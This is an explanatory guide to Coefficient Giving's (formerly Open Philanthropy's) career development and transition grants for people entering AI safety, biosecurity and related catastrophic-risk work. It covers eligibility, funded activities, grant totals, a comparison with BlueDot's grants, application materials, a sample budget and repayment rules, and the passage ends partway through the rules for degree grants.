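# Open Philanthropy's Career Development and Transition Funding (now run by Coefficient Giving): What It Pays For and Who Can Apply

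## What the program is, who runs it and how its scope grew

Career development and transition funding is a grant program for individuals who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and from engineered or natural pandemics. The money can go toward a graduate degree, an unpaid internship, a few months of independent study or a search for a new line of work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco, started the program in 2020. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still runs the program. Applications were open with no closing date as of May 2026, the date of the latest notice on Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* page.

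That notice announced that BlueDot Impact would help evaluate applications for several weeks. BlueDot is a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety (technical research meant to make advanced AI systems behave as intended) and biosecurity (work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous biological events). A later post, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), dates from after August 2026. It refers newcomers to BlueDot, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and a new scheme for founders, but does not mention this program. The omission is weak evidence about the program's status, since the post is mostly about large grants to organizations. Coefficient Giving promises to post any changes on the program page, so it is worth checking that page before planning around a grant.

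### The change of name

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy was in effect the outsourced staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It researched causes and recommended grants, which Good Ventures funded. By 2025 it was also raising and directing money from other donors, including a dozen partners in a fund to fight lead poisoning. On November 18, 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

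Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the reasons for the name change. Outsiders treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same organization, or confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations. The word "open" also fit less well than it had in the early years, when the organization published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts. It stopped doing this as it grew.

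Older grant pages and forum posts about the program use the old name but concern the same funder. Coefficient Giving has also turned its internal programs into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund has its own selection of featured grants in place of one central database, which makes small grants to individuals harder for outsiders to track. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, Coefficient Giving's page for one fund, now lists career support among that fund's purposes. The figures at the top of the page, more than 250 grants and more than $400 million, cover the whole fund, not just this program.

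### Why a funder pays individuals

Coefficient Giving defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could do severe or even irreversible harm to people on a global scale. It gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Loss of human control over advanced AI would be another. Most dangerous technologies and disease outbreaks fall outside this definition because they don't threaten harm on that scale.

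The program's documents also often use the terms "capacity building" and "career capital." Capacity building is the funder's name for increasing the number and ability of people who work on a problem, rather than paying for the work itself. Career capital means skills, credentials, contacts, experience and anything else that makes a person more able to do useful work later. Examples include a master's degree in machine learning for a future AI safety researcher, or an unpaid internship at a biosecurity think tank, even if the intern produces nothing notable there.

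The program pays individuals because, according to Coefficient Giving, few people research global catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them, and the work attracts little money from other philanthropists or institutions. Coefficient Giving can supply money faster than it can supply trained people. In its 2026 post on scaling up, it reported more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them.

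Grants to organizations only partly relieve that shortage. An organization with a new grant can hire people who can already do the job, but it has less reason to pay a software engineer for the several months of study she needs to become qualified, particularly if she might then work elsewhere. Universities fund some of this preparation, but for their own purposes. A grant to the individual pays for those months directly and leaves her free to choose where to go afterwards.

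The program also serves the funder's own interests. On an older page about the team behind it, Open Philanthropy described the team's work as finding and supporting people who are or could become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees." Someone who receives a small grant to retrain may return in five years seeking a large grant for an organization.

Coefficient Giving's recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, calls capacity building "extremely leveraged" and attributes much of what the organization's catastrophic-risk teams have achieved to earlier work of this kind. This is a funder's judgment of its own record, in a document meant to attract staff. It also covers the whole capacity-building portfolio, including support for organizations and professional networks, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single career grant. The surveys that Open Philanthropy ran in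 2020 and 2023 are a better source on how well the funding works.

### From graduate scholarships to careers at any stage

Before this program existed, Open Philanthropy funded individuals in two narrower fields. One scheme supported people pursuing or exploring careers in AI policy. Good Ventures puts its total at $594,240, net of $700 returned in September 2020. The other supported study and work on global catastrophic biological risks, which are biological events that could cause sudden and extraordinarily widespread disaster. Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* records about $1,357,237 for 2019 and 2020.

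The program that Open Philanthropy launched in 2020 covered a broader range of subjects than either, but it was only for people early in their careers and was originally meant to pay for graduate study. It was called "early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future." The last phrase comes from longtermism, the view that decisions made today should give heavy weight to their effects on people who may live centuries from now. When Open Philanthropy reopened the program for a new round, it described the support as "primarily" for graduate study but also allowed other one-off ways of building career capital. It reserved the funding for people who did not qualify for the separate biosecurity program.

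So for some years there were two doors. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity Scholarships* page, which survives from the Open Philanthropy period, describes support for a small group of people early in their careers whose chief interest was catastrophic biological risk. They could ask for a master's or doctoral package of tuition plus a living and travel stipend, or for the cost of an internship, a summer in an academic laboratory or an independent project. An applicant who met the criteria for the biosecurity program was to apply only there, as Bastian Stern, who helped run the early-career program at Open Philanthropy, told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement concerned with using evidence to find the most effective ways of helping others, and its forum is where Open Philanthropy announced most changes to the program.)

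The early-career program also had application deadlines at first. One round was due to close on January 21, 2022. Stern explained that many candidates apply just before a deadline and that prospective graduate students usually have to accept their offers in mid-April, so a mid-March deadline would have left only about four weeks to process applications. Open Philanthropy then extended the January deadline to June 1, 2022, and later dropped it. Fixed rounds make sense for people tied to the admissions cycle, but open-ended applications are easier for someone who wants to leave a job in August.

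The larger revision came around December 2023, when Open Philanthropy announced that it had renamed the program career development and transition funding. People later in their careers could now apply, and the program page listed activities besides degrees, including postdoctoral positions, professional certificates and online courses. The program also absorbed the Biosecurity Scholarship, whose last listed deadline had been October 11, 2022. Open Philanthropy reserved the option of separating the two again, and the current page still includes that reservation, but for now aspiring biosecurity specialists and AI researchers use the same application form.

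The program changed less in practice than the announcement might suggest. Open Philanthropy said that it had already been funding a wide range of activities and that the old page, which emphasized graduate study, was out of date. It thought no less of degrees than before and expected funding for them to remain a large fraction of the program's grants.

That expectation is somewhat at odds with the funder's current sense of urgency. In the 2026 post on scaling up, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, may arrive within the next few years. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. If the shorter forecasts are right, funding a three-month transition into an existing team looks like a much better use of money. But the post also acknowledges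 considerable uncertainty and argues that most of the organization's work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer, which would make long degrees a hedge. Coefficient Giving does not say on the program page whether the balance between degrees and shorter transitions has shifted, and it still lists graduate study first among the things it will fund.

### How much money the program has awarded

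Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published totals for the program, but these can't simply be added together. The first two figures below come from Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2022 pages titled *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. The other three are successive versions of one running total, from Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* (November 2024), Open Philanthropy (April 2025) and Good Ventures again (June 2025).

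| Funding | Published total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career funding | about $1,766,373 | Award of February 2021, over two years |
| Early-career funding | about $4,830,145 | Award of February 2022, over two years |
| Career development and transitions | $6,412,496 | Grants from 2022 to 2024, as of November 2024 |
| Career development and transitions | $6,725,013 | Grants from 2022 to 2024, as of April 2025 |
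| Career development and transitions | $7,486,651 | Grants from 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025 |

The last three rows are successive versions of the same figure, so the grants counted in the $6.4 million are also counted in the $7.5 million. Adding the three rows would give $20.6 million, nearly three times the true figure.

The running total begins in 2022, so it may include some or all of the $4.83 million award that Open Philanthropy dated to February 2022. From February 2021 to June 2025, the program therefore awarded between about $9.3 million, if the running total includes the whole award, and about $14.1 million, if it includes none of it. Both figures are uncertain because Open Philanthropy marked the 2021 and 2022 totals as estimates that depended on future tuition costs and exchange rates.

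The range above should exclude biosecurity grants made before the merger, which Open Philanthropy reported separately. It has published two figures for the 2022 scholarships at different times, $985,926 and $2,426,491. The larger one is in its *Scholarship (Various)* listing, along with $352,312 for 2023. Good Ventures gives an undated total of $520,252 for people early in biosecurity careers, which may overlap with the other figures and should also be excluded.

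Applicants can't work out the size of a typical grant from these totals, because Open Philanthropy published them without the number of recipients. Even a correct average would be misleading, because it would combine grants as different as several years of tuition at an expensive university and three months of rent.

The June 2025 figure appears to be the newest. It is small compared with what Coefficient Giving now spends on the same risks. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and another $352 million in August 2026 alone. The program's entire total for 2022 to 2025 is less than an average day's commitments in that month. Coefficient Giving sets no maximum number of grants and says it will fund any application that meets its standard. It has not said publicly whether the program has grown with its other spending since June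 2025.

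## Checking whether a person and a plan fit

### Who may apply

Coefficient Giving accepts applicants at any career stage, whether they already work on global catastrophic risks, want to switch from another field, or are just starting out. The program page lists no age limit, and applicants don't need a particular degree, employer or nationality. Coefficient Giving especially encourages women and people of color to apply.

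Applicants may live in any country. In 2025 Open Philanthropy added a footnote saying it might decline to make an award if it could not comply with local laws. The current page omits the footnote, but legal limits still apply, and Coefficient Giving checks for legal restrictions on the funding before it formally recommends any grant. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, more than 99% of the grants it has recommended were eventually approved. The most likely exceptions are grantees who are breaking a legal requirement or are in a place it cannot fund because of international laws or restrictions. That answer is for organizations, and the 99% figure covers only grants that staff had already decided to recommend. Still, someone living under international sanctions should write to the program before resigning from a job.

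Coefficient Giving does not mention visas on the program page. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, a two-year early-career program that closed to applications in 2023, also took applicants from any country but could not sponsor visas. An applicant who plans to study or intern abroad may have to handle immigration without the funder's help.

### What the grants pay for

Coefficient Giving illustrates the scope of the program with nine hypothetical applicants:

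| Applicant | Proposed activity | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year undergraduate | Master's or PhD in machine learning, leading to research on AI risks | Not stated |
| Person aiming for a biosecurity career | Unpaid internship at a biosecurity think tank | Not stated |
| Former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company | Independent study and exploring careers in reducing AI risks | 6 months |
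| Person aiming for a government policy job | Law school or a master's in public policy | Not stated |
| Recent physics PhD | Self-guided machine learning curriculum and projects in interpretability | 6 months |
| Software engineer | Independent study for information security certifications | 3 months |
| Experienced management consultant | Exploring uses for existing skills and applying for jobs | 3 months |
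| PhD graduate in an unrelated area of computational biology | Learning about DNA synthesis screening | 4 months |
| Professor in a technical field | Sabbatical to explore AI safety or AI governance | 1 year |

Interpretability is research into how the computations inside an AI model produce its outputs. In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA check orders to avoid supplying someone with material for making a dangerous pathogen.

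The list is not exhaustive, and resembling someone on it does not guarantee a grant. The lengths Coefficient Giving states on the list range from three months to a year, but it has not published a minimum or maximum.

**Graduate study.** A grant for a degree can cover both tuition and living costs. The program page mentions only "funding for graduate study," but Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* for grant recipients refers to funding for both. Open Philanthropy also told applicants to the Century Fellowship, which did not cover tuition, that career development funding did. Grants may not cover the full cost of every degree. The subject need not be technical. The examples include law and public policy, and the instructions for people applying to several programs mention history PhDs.

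**Postdocs and sabbaticals.** Coefficient Giving lists postdocs (temporary research posts for people who have finished a doctorate) among the activities it will support, though none of the nine hypothetical applicants wants one. Most postdocs come with a salary, so the program seems most likely to fund one when a laboratory would take the researcher but has no money to pay her. The only guidance on sabbaticals is the example of the professor in the table. Universities often pay part of a professor's salary during a sabbatical, and Coefficient Giving does not say whether a grant would cover the rest, replace the whole salary or pay someone else to teach the professor's classes.

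For **unpaid internships**, the grant takes the place of a wage. Coefficient Giving doesn't address internships that pay something but too little to live on. The pay could complicate a grant, because under Open Philanthropy's guidelines a paid opportunity during the grant period normally pauses or extends the grant. An applicant with such an offer should tell Coefficient Giving the amount and ask how it would affect the grant.

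**Independent study, online courses and certifications.** Lost income is usually the main expense in these plans. The software engineer in the table will have to pay exam fees, but three months without a salary will cost her far more. Coefficient Giving also lists online courses and professional certifications as activities in their own right, but it does not say whether it would pay only the fee for someone who studies in the evenings while working full-time.

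**Career exploration and transition periods.** The management consultant does not yet know which job she wants, so she proposes to spend three months finding out where her skills would be useful and applying for relevant jobs. The former machine learning engineer has a similar plan with more study. Applicants can therefore be unsure which job they want, although both of these people have a general direction and a limited time to explore it.

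The grant pays for "career transition and exploration periods" in which someone carries out a plan. The funder does not call it "bridge funding," a common term for money to live on between jobs. Applicants have to describe how the planned activity will help them enter or move into a suitable career. The consultant can meet that requirement even though part of her plan is a job search, but she could not if she had been laid off and wanted three months' rent while she looked for another ordinary consulting job.

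A harder case is an AI safety researcher whose employer shuts down and who wants a similar job elsewhere. She herself is clearly eligible, since the program is open to people already in the field. But Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether a gap between two similar jobs counts as a transition. Her plan would fit the published description better if she used the gap to learn something she needed for a different role.

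Open Philanthropy's decision to close the Century Fellowship suggests that the funder cares a lot about applicants having a definite activity in mind. The fellowship paid at least $100,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy chose fellows mainly for their abilities and motivation, expecting their plans to change considerably. It closed the program because it had come to think that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. Someone who wants two years to work out what to do is asking for roughly what the fellowship used to provide.

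Coefficient Giving describes the activities it funds as "one-off," but a person can apparently receive more than one grant, since one past recipient held two for successive stages of his career. It does not publish a list of allowable costs. The program page doesn't mention health insurance, childcare, a computer or the cost of moving to another city, but the funder may still cover them. The Century Fellowship had a separate health insurance stipend of $14,050 a year for fellows in the United States, but applicants to this program may not get one.

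### Which subjects count

Coefficient Giving is mainly interested in AI and biological risks, but it will consider careers related to other risks. It also links to 80,000 Hours' list of promising careers and endorses many of them, though not all.

AI safety has the most examples. The undergraduate, the physicist and the machine learning engineer are all heading toward it, and the professor may be. Coefficient Giving's call for projects, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, gives a fuller idea of what the funder considers relevant. It lists technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), model evaluation, forecasting, governance and policy, information security and the economics of AI, and it says the field needs people from outside computer science. That call has its own budget and criteria, so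 its list does not determine who is eligible for career funding. But an economist unsure whether her subject is too far from AI safety can take some encouragement from it.

In AI governance and policy, the clearest example is someone who wants to go to law school or take a master's in public policy and then work in government. But many AI policy questions have little to do with catastrophe. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals for AI governance projects, it excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI." The career program has no such written exclusion, but it requires applicants to explain how their career could reduce catastrophic risk or improve the long-term future. Someone who wants to specialize in AI and copyright, for example, would struggle to write that explanation.

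The same applies in biosecurity. The think-tank intern and the computational biologist both want to work on biological threats that could become catastrophic. Someone who plans to specialize in routine hospital infections would be working on a serious problem, but she would have to show how her work bears on catastrophic threats.

Information security matters here partly because anyone who stole a powerful AI model could run it without the developer's safeguards. The call for AI projects lists securing frontier models as a reason to train more security specialists. The engineer in the table has a less specific goal. She wants to help an organization that reduces catastrophic risk by keeping its systems secure.

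In a footnote to its 2025 program page, Open Philanthropy defined the remaining category, "otherwise improve the long-term future," as actions that could improve the course of civilization "over millions of years or even longer timeframes." Its main example was reducing the risk of human extinction, though it said there might be other ways. Under that definition, work on better schools or a cleaner river would not qualify merely because future generations would benefit. The current page uses the phrase without the footnote.

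Applicants don't have to meet that definition if their work would reduce global catastrophic risk. For example, someone who wants to prevent an extreme pandemic to protect people alive today has a suitable goal, whatever they think about the distant future.

Coefficient Giving's program page has no examples of careers in reducing the risks of nuclear war or extreme climate change. The page for a different program, the Century Fellowship, did list both as potential areas, along with conflict between great powers and research to identify new problems. This suggests the funder considered these areas relevant in 2023, so applying to work in one of them is reasonable, but Coefficient Giving still states a preference for work on AI and biological risks.

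### Doubtful cases

**Undergraduate degrees.** A current undergraduate can apply for money for a later master's or PhD, as the first hypothetical applicant does. Coefficient Giving neither lists funding for the undergraduate degree itself nor rules it out, and its list of activities is explicitly open-ended. The funder previously ran a separate scholarship for undergraduates at universities in the United States and Britain who did not qualify there as domestic students for admission and financial aid. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended about $2.2 million for it in June 2022. The latest deadlines Open Philanthropy listed for the scholarship were in September 2023 and March 2024. Unpaid internships and independent study are on the current program's list, and the program is open to people just starting their careers, but no example shows a student doing either between terms.

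**Part-time study.** Coefficient Giving does not say on the program page whether a degree must be full-time. The *Educational Scholarship Guidelines* cover students who switch to part-time "if we've funded you for full-time study." That wording allows for grants that are part-time from the start but doesn't show that any exist. The evidence is better for activities other than degrees. Coefficient Giving reports that one past recipient had a grant for four months of part-time self-study and internships. The guidelines also allow people to take part-time jobs during a grant for independent study, with the grant's length or amount adjusted.

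**Degrees already under way.** Coefficient Giving does not say on the page whether students midway through a program can apply for money for the remaining years. It does say that it may help people whose existing funding comes with significant restrictions, such as limits on their research or a requirement to teach, and this could include doctoral students partway through their degrees.

**Journalism school.** Open Philanthropy's 2023 announcement of the program's wider scope included a tenth example, a person who wants to attend journalism school to cover topics relevant to the long-term future. The example was still on the program page in 2025 but is gone from the 2026 version. The instructions for people applying to several kinds of degree now mention "policy schools" instead of journalism schools. These matching edits look deliberate, but Coefficient Giving hasn't explained them or said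 that it no longer funds journalism degrees. A prospective journalism student should ask before applying. For someone who already has the skills and wants to make something, the call for AI projects covers newsletters, podcasts, documentaries and books.

**Continuing research.** The program can fund research, including that of doctoral students and postdocs. An established researcher who wants a year's salary to continue the same work is a doubtful case. She is eligible as a person because she is "already pursuing" a relevant career, but the program funds activities that build career capital, and it asks how the activity will help the applicant enter or transition into a career path. Proposing only to write the next paper doesn't show this. Coefficient Giving has not drawn an exact line, but a researcher who needs to learn a new method or change fields has a stronger case than one who only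 needs a salary.

She also can't count on the AI capacity-building call, which is not primarily for direct research. Coefficient Giving has invited research proposals through other calls, but the deadlines have passed for two that might have suited her. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which was open to individuals as well as organizations, closed on January 25, 2026, and a call from its biosecurity team closed on May 11, 2026.

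### Projects, events and organizations

Some people who find the career program want to run a course, conference, discussion group or new nonprofit instead. Coefficient Giving has other funding calls for these projects, several of which are open to individuals without an organization.

The call for AI capacity-building projects is the broadest. It covers training and mentorship, events, groups, media, career advice and shared office space, and it accepts part-time projects. Its hypothetical examples include a weekly London meetup for mid-career professionals and a two-week bootcamp in interpretability. Someone who wants to teach the bootcamp should apply to this call, but career funding is the place to look for someone who needs to cover her rent while she learns the subject.

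Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk* covers fellowships, courses, conferences, retreats and similar activities on subjects other than AI, such as biosecurity, forecasting and effective altruism. Past grants went to Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in existential risk, and to a workshop on using AI to help people reason better. Coefficient Giving prefers applications for AI events to come through the AI call, but says that choosing the wrong call is unlikely to affect the result. It accepts applications to both calls on a rolling basis and aims to decide most within three months, compared with six weeks for career funding.

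The AI call links university groups to a separate page, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of programs included a University Organizer Fellowship for people who direct or support student groups. The same list had grants for academics who wanted to develop university courses on relevant topics. A professor's sabbatical to learn about AI safety matches an example in the career program, but time to write a course about it fits the course grants better. The list also included scholarship deadlines that had already passed, so anyone interested in the course grants should check that they are still available.

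People who want to start an AI safety organization can look at Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a scheme for founders that it was promoting in September 2026. People whose plans to move into AI safety fit the career program could also consider BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, which are for people who can show they have already begun to act on their plans.

Some plans could fit more than one of these programs. The team behind the AI call encourages people to apply when in doubt. It may pass an application to another Coefficient Giving program that suits it better, and it tells the applicant if it does. The career program's page contains no such offer, so anyone whose plan is half training and half project should ask which form to use.

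## Preparing the application and how it is judged

### Choosing between the program and BlueDot

Someone planning a few months of full-time study to move into AI safety or biosecurity can apply for either career development and transition funding or BlueDot's Career Transition Grants. For a degree, the first is the clearer choice, because BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's or PhD. BlueDot thinks a degree isn't the most direct route into the work for most people, though it allows exceptions.

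| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | No published range | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Time to a decision | Aims for six weeks | About two weeks |
| Graduate degrees | Yes | Generally no |
| Part-time plans | Has funded at least one | No |
| Location | Any country, within legal limits | Cannot send money to 23 countries and territories |
| Help besides money | None promised | Advice, introductions and a community of people making similar moves |

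BlueDot's list of excluded places includes China, India and Russia, so it is not an option for many people. The restriction depends on where the money goes, so an Indian citizen living in London may be eligible, but she should check with BlueDot before applying.

As of November 2026, BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 of these grants, an average of about $63,000. A few grants near the maximum could have raised that average, and BlueDot doesn't publish how many months the grants cover. The average can't be used to estimate what Coefficient Giving pays.

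For requests under $20,000, BlueDot has a separate scheme, Rapid Grants, which can cover living costs as well as project expenses. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* reports a total of $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200, so most must have been too small to cover living costs for long. BlueDot also offers Media Grants for journalists, writers and creators, and Seed Grants for new projects and organizations. BlueDot will redirect applicants who choose the wrong form.

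Along with giving advice, BlueDot requires recipients to send weekly updates on what they produced and how their thinking changed, check in regularly with a contact there, and write a short report at the end. If they find a full-time job during the grant, they must return the remaining money. The introductions may be worth the paperwork for someone leaving a corporate job who knows nobody in AI safety, but may not be for a researcher who already has a supervisor and colleagues.

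Older advice about BlueDot's grants can be out of date. In April 2026, BlueDot still described the Career Transition Grant as funding for AI safety work by people in its network, such as those who had taken or taught its courses, and asked for a one- or two-page proposal. It has since added biosecurity, opened the grant to people with no connection to BlueDot, and replaced the proposal with a form that takes about 45 minutes.

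The two programs are also linked by funding. Good Ventures records a three-year, $25,649,888 grant to BlueDot for general support, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. BlueDot decides on its own grants, but its decision on an application isn't a wholly independent second opinion.

Coefficient Giving announced a joint evaluation in May 2026 but kept the final decision on each application. The notice was still on the program page in July. The arrangement was meant to last several weeks, so it would normally have ended by autumn, but Coefficient Giving has not announced its end. It also didn't say whether BlueDot would consider the same people for its own grants, so anyone who wants to be considered by both organizations should fill in both forms.

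Neither funder publishes a rule against applying to both. But Coefficient Giving may turn down people who have equivalent support from elsewhere, so it would probably decline someone with a BlueDot grant for the same six months. Someone who needs to give notice at work soon could reasonably apply to BlueDot first, since it should reply within about two weeks.

### What to submit

Coefficient Giving asks for:

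- a proposal of up to 250 words
- a personal statement of up to 250 words
- an approximate budget of up to half a page
- a CV or resume of up to two pages
- undergraduate and graduate transcripts, where applicable
- answers to a few other questions on the form

The proposal and personal statement are now limited to 250 words each, half of what Open Philanthropy allowed in 2025. An applicant working from a friend's successful 2025 application therefore has to make the same case more briefly. It makes sense to use the proposal to describe the activity and where it leads, and the personal statement to explain why the applicant is likely to do it well. Repeating the CV would waste much of the personal statement.

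Some of the other questions may be about money. Stern once defended the detailed financial section on an Open Philanthropy scholarship form against the complaint that applicants had to give too much information too early. He said that asking only the most promising candidates for those details at a second stage would have made each decision take longer. He was discussing a different program, but it is still sensible to have figures for savings, income and other aid ready before opening the form.

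People applying to graduate schools or for internships don't need to wait for an offer before applying for funding, because Coefficient Giving knows they usually can't say yet which places will admit them. Someone applying to several related programs with a similar career in mind should send one application and name the options in the proposal and budget. The funder's example is a person applying to law schools and public policy master's programs to pursue a career in policy. Someone applying to policy schools and history PhD programs, with a clearly different career in mind for each, should send separate applications.

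Whether someone needs one application or two depends on the careers she is considering more than the departments she is applying to. A person who applies for master's degrees in machine learning and public policy might want to become a technical adviser in government with either degree, and one application could explain that. If the machine learning degree would lead to laboratory research and the public policy degree to a job in a legislature, she needs two applications to make two different arguments.

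A joint application makes the budget harder, because a three-year law degree and a two-year policy degree can differ greatly in cost. One line for each school, with tuition, living costs and any expected financial aid, would show the funder what it might be agreeing to. The budget should still fit on half a page.

Prospective graduate students usually have to accept offers by mid-April. To get a funding decision by April 15, a student would need to apply by March 4 if the decision takes the target six weeks, but it could take longer. Applying in December or January leaves time for follow-up questions. A student who waits until all her offers arrive in March may have to accept a place before she knows how she will pay for it.

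### What the funder looks for

Coefficient Giving's criteria can be summarized as four: the applicant's engagement with the risks, their ability, a reasoned account of how the activity would reduce risk, and whether the money would make a difference. It does not publish a scoring system.

The program is "particularly interested" in people who have thought deeply about global catastrophic risks or the long-term future, but it also takes people who are only starting out. An applicant who writes that AI is the most important issue of our time and that she is passionate about it makes a weak case, because thousands of people could write the same thing. It would be more convincing to name a specific problem, say why it seems neglected or tractable, and mention something she has already done about it, such as finishing a course or writing a critique of a paper.

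The second criterion is having skills and abilities that could lead to a substantial contribution. Even a very accomplished applicant can fail here if she doesn't connect her record to the work she wants to do. Ten years in hospital administration might be excellent preparation for running a biosecurity program, but a reader who sees only job titles may not realize that. Coefficient Giving doesn't list a work sample among its required materials, so most of the evidence has to come from the CV and transcripts. BlueDot puts more weight on recent action and asks for links to work, though it accepts strong work from other fields.

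The path has two parts, from the activity to the career and from the career to reduced risk, and applicants can easily leave one out. One applicant might explain convincingly how a master's in machine learning would get her hired at an AI company, but never say what she would do there to make a disaster less likely. Another might write 200 words on the dangers of engineered pandemics and leave 50 for why she needs a degree in epidemiology. BlueDot asks for the same reasoning, which it calls a "theory of change," or an explanation of how the work would lead to the intended result.

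Coefficient Giving accepts that plans may be "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", but wants evidence that the applicant has thought about them critically and in reasonable detail. An applicant can therefore admit that research jobs are scarce and say what she would do if she didn't get one. Hiding the difficulty would probably hurt her more than admitting it, since a reader who knows the field will already be aware of it.

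Finally, Coefficient Giving looks for people who can't otherwise find enough funding, or whose funding comes with significant restrictions, because it wants its money to make a difference. A doctoral student with a full stipend and complete freedom to choose her topic would have a weak case. Her case would be stronger if teaching or her supervisor's unrelated project took up most of her time. An application can also fail if it doesn't mention other funding sources, because the reader can't tell whether a university or employer would have paid.

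BlueDot's test is looser. An applicant can argue that the grant would let her start sooner, work full-time or try something more ambitious, even if she could make the move without it. For example, an engineer with enough savings to live on for six months could say that without a grant she would wait two years before risking them. Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether savings count as funding available elsewhere. But it features a past recipient who estimated that he would have made the move several months later without the grant, so in practice a delay may be enough. The engineer should explain her situation plainly and let the funder judge.

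### An invented budget

The applicant in this example and all her figures are invented. She is a network engineer at a hospital in Ohio who wants to help protect advanced AI models from theft. She plans to study full-time for six months and asks for $30,000.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | 6 months at $4,500 | $27,000 |
| Courses and exams | 2 courses at $500 and 2 exams at $400 | $1,800 |
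| Travel | 2 trips at $600 | $1,200 |
| **Total** | | **$30,000** |

Living costs make up 90% of the request, so they need the most explanation. The monthly figure could be $2,000 for rent and utilities, $600 for food, $650 for health insurance, $350 for transport and phone, $300 for loan payments and $600 set aside for tax. Coefficient Giving publishes no standard monthly rate, and it may not accept every item. But a reader can check these numbers against the cost of living in Ohio more easily than a request for her old salary.

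She also has to justify the six months. Cutting one month would save $4,500, more than the courses, exams and travel put together. She might plan three months for the courses and exams, two for a practical project to show employers, and one for applying for jobs. If she could do the project alongside the courses, a careful reader will wonder why she didn't ask for four months.

She can't count on a second grant if her job search outlasts the first. Mathieu Putz of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team wrote that the program's grants are one-off by default, and that when it funds independent research, it sometimes warns people that renewal is unlikely. Most grant periods were shorter than a year, with PhDs the main exception he could think of. He guessed that most recipients found paid positions in less than a year. She should therefore fit the job search into the six months and say in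 her proposal how she would support herself if it took longer.

For the courses and exams, she needs to show that employers in her intended field value these certificates. Job advertisements from two or three such employers would be good evidence. She should also explain why free materials wouldn't be enough and say whether the hospital would pay. If it would, she should remove that cost from the budget.

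The travel line is small, but "networking" doesn't explain why a $600 trip is better than a free video call. She could instead write that one trip is to a security conference where several of the teams she wants to join will be recruiting, and the other is to spend two days with a team that has agreed to review her project. If the conference offers travel grants, she should apply for one first.

She would still need to explain why she can't study in the evenings. Six months at 35 hours a week is about 910 hours. At ten hours a week alongside a full-time job, the same study would take 91 weeks, or about 21 months. This comparison is a simple way to show what the grant would change, provided she can also explain why 21 months is too long.

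The same request would fall within BlueDot's range and be a little under half the size of its average grant. BlueDot would also ask for milestones, which she could take from her timetable. If she cut the plan to three months and kept the other costs the same, the total would fall to $16,500, and she would need to apply for a Rapid Grant instead.

### From submission to decision

Coefficient Giving assesses applications as they arrive rather than in batches. It aims to review each one within six weeks but warns that it may sometimes take longer. Applicants who need an answer sooner can say so on the form, and Coefficient Giving may be able to speed up the decision. A university's reply deadline is a better reason to give than simply wanting a quick answer.

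Coefficient Giving now approves some of its other grants much faster. In its 2026 post on scaling up, it reported that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and that it had approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also called staff time the main limit on its work. It didn't mention career grants in the post, and its six-week aim hasn't changed since 2025, so it would be risky to resign from a job expecting an answer in 12 days.

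During the review, Coefficient Giving may ask for more information or hold a short video interview. It doesn't interview everyone, so not being invited isn't necessarily a bad sign. It may also ask outside advisors for help, which applicants agree to when they submit. AI safety and biosecurity are small fields, so an advisor could be someone the applicant knows. Applicants who haven't told their employer they want to leave should raise this with the program before submitting.

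The program has no quota, so one strong applicant doesn't take a place from another, but the bar may still be high. When Stern described the same policy for Open Philanthropy's undergraduate scholarship, he guessed that there would be only a handful of awards. He also said that most of the criteria were qualitative and hard to turn into anything candidates could use to estimate their chances.

Coefficient Giving has not published an acceptance rate for career development and transition funding, or the applicant and recipient numbers needed to calculate one. BlueDot publishes how many grants it has made but not how many people applied. Coefficient Giving plans to reply to every applicant, but it doesn't promise to explain rejections or say how long unsuccessful applicants should wait before reapplying.

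## What a grant requires, and what became of recipients

Once the money arrives, a recipient's main duty is to tell the funder when her circumstances change. Open Philanthropy called these rules a notification policy, but some changes also require the recipient to pay money back. Coefficient Giving's website had the same text in July 2026 that Open Philanthropy was using in March 2025. All the rules are defaults, and staff can make exceptions.

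The policy has one set of rules for graduate degrees and another for everything else. The second set also applies to grants for exam preparation or a job search, although its heading is "Research Scholarship Guidelines."

### Rules for degrees

A student who finishes or leaves her degree before the grant period ends normally returns a share of the money proportional to the time left, as far as her university allows. If she received $80,000 for a two-year master's and left after 18 months, she would owe $20,000, since a quarter of the period remained. She presumably wouldn't have to return tuition that the university won't refund.

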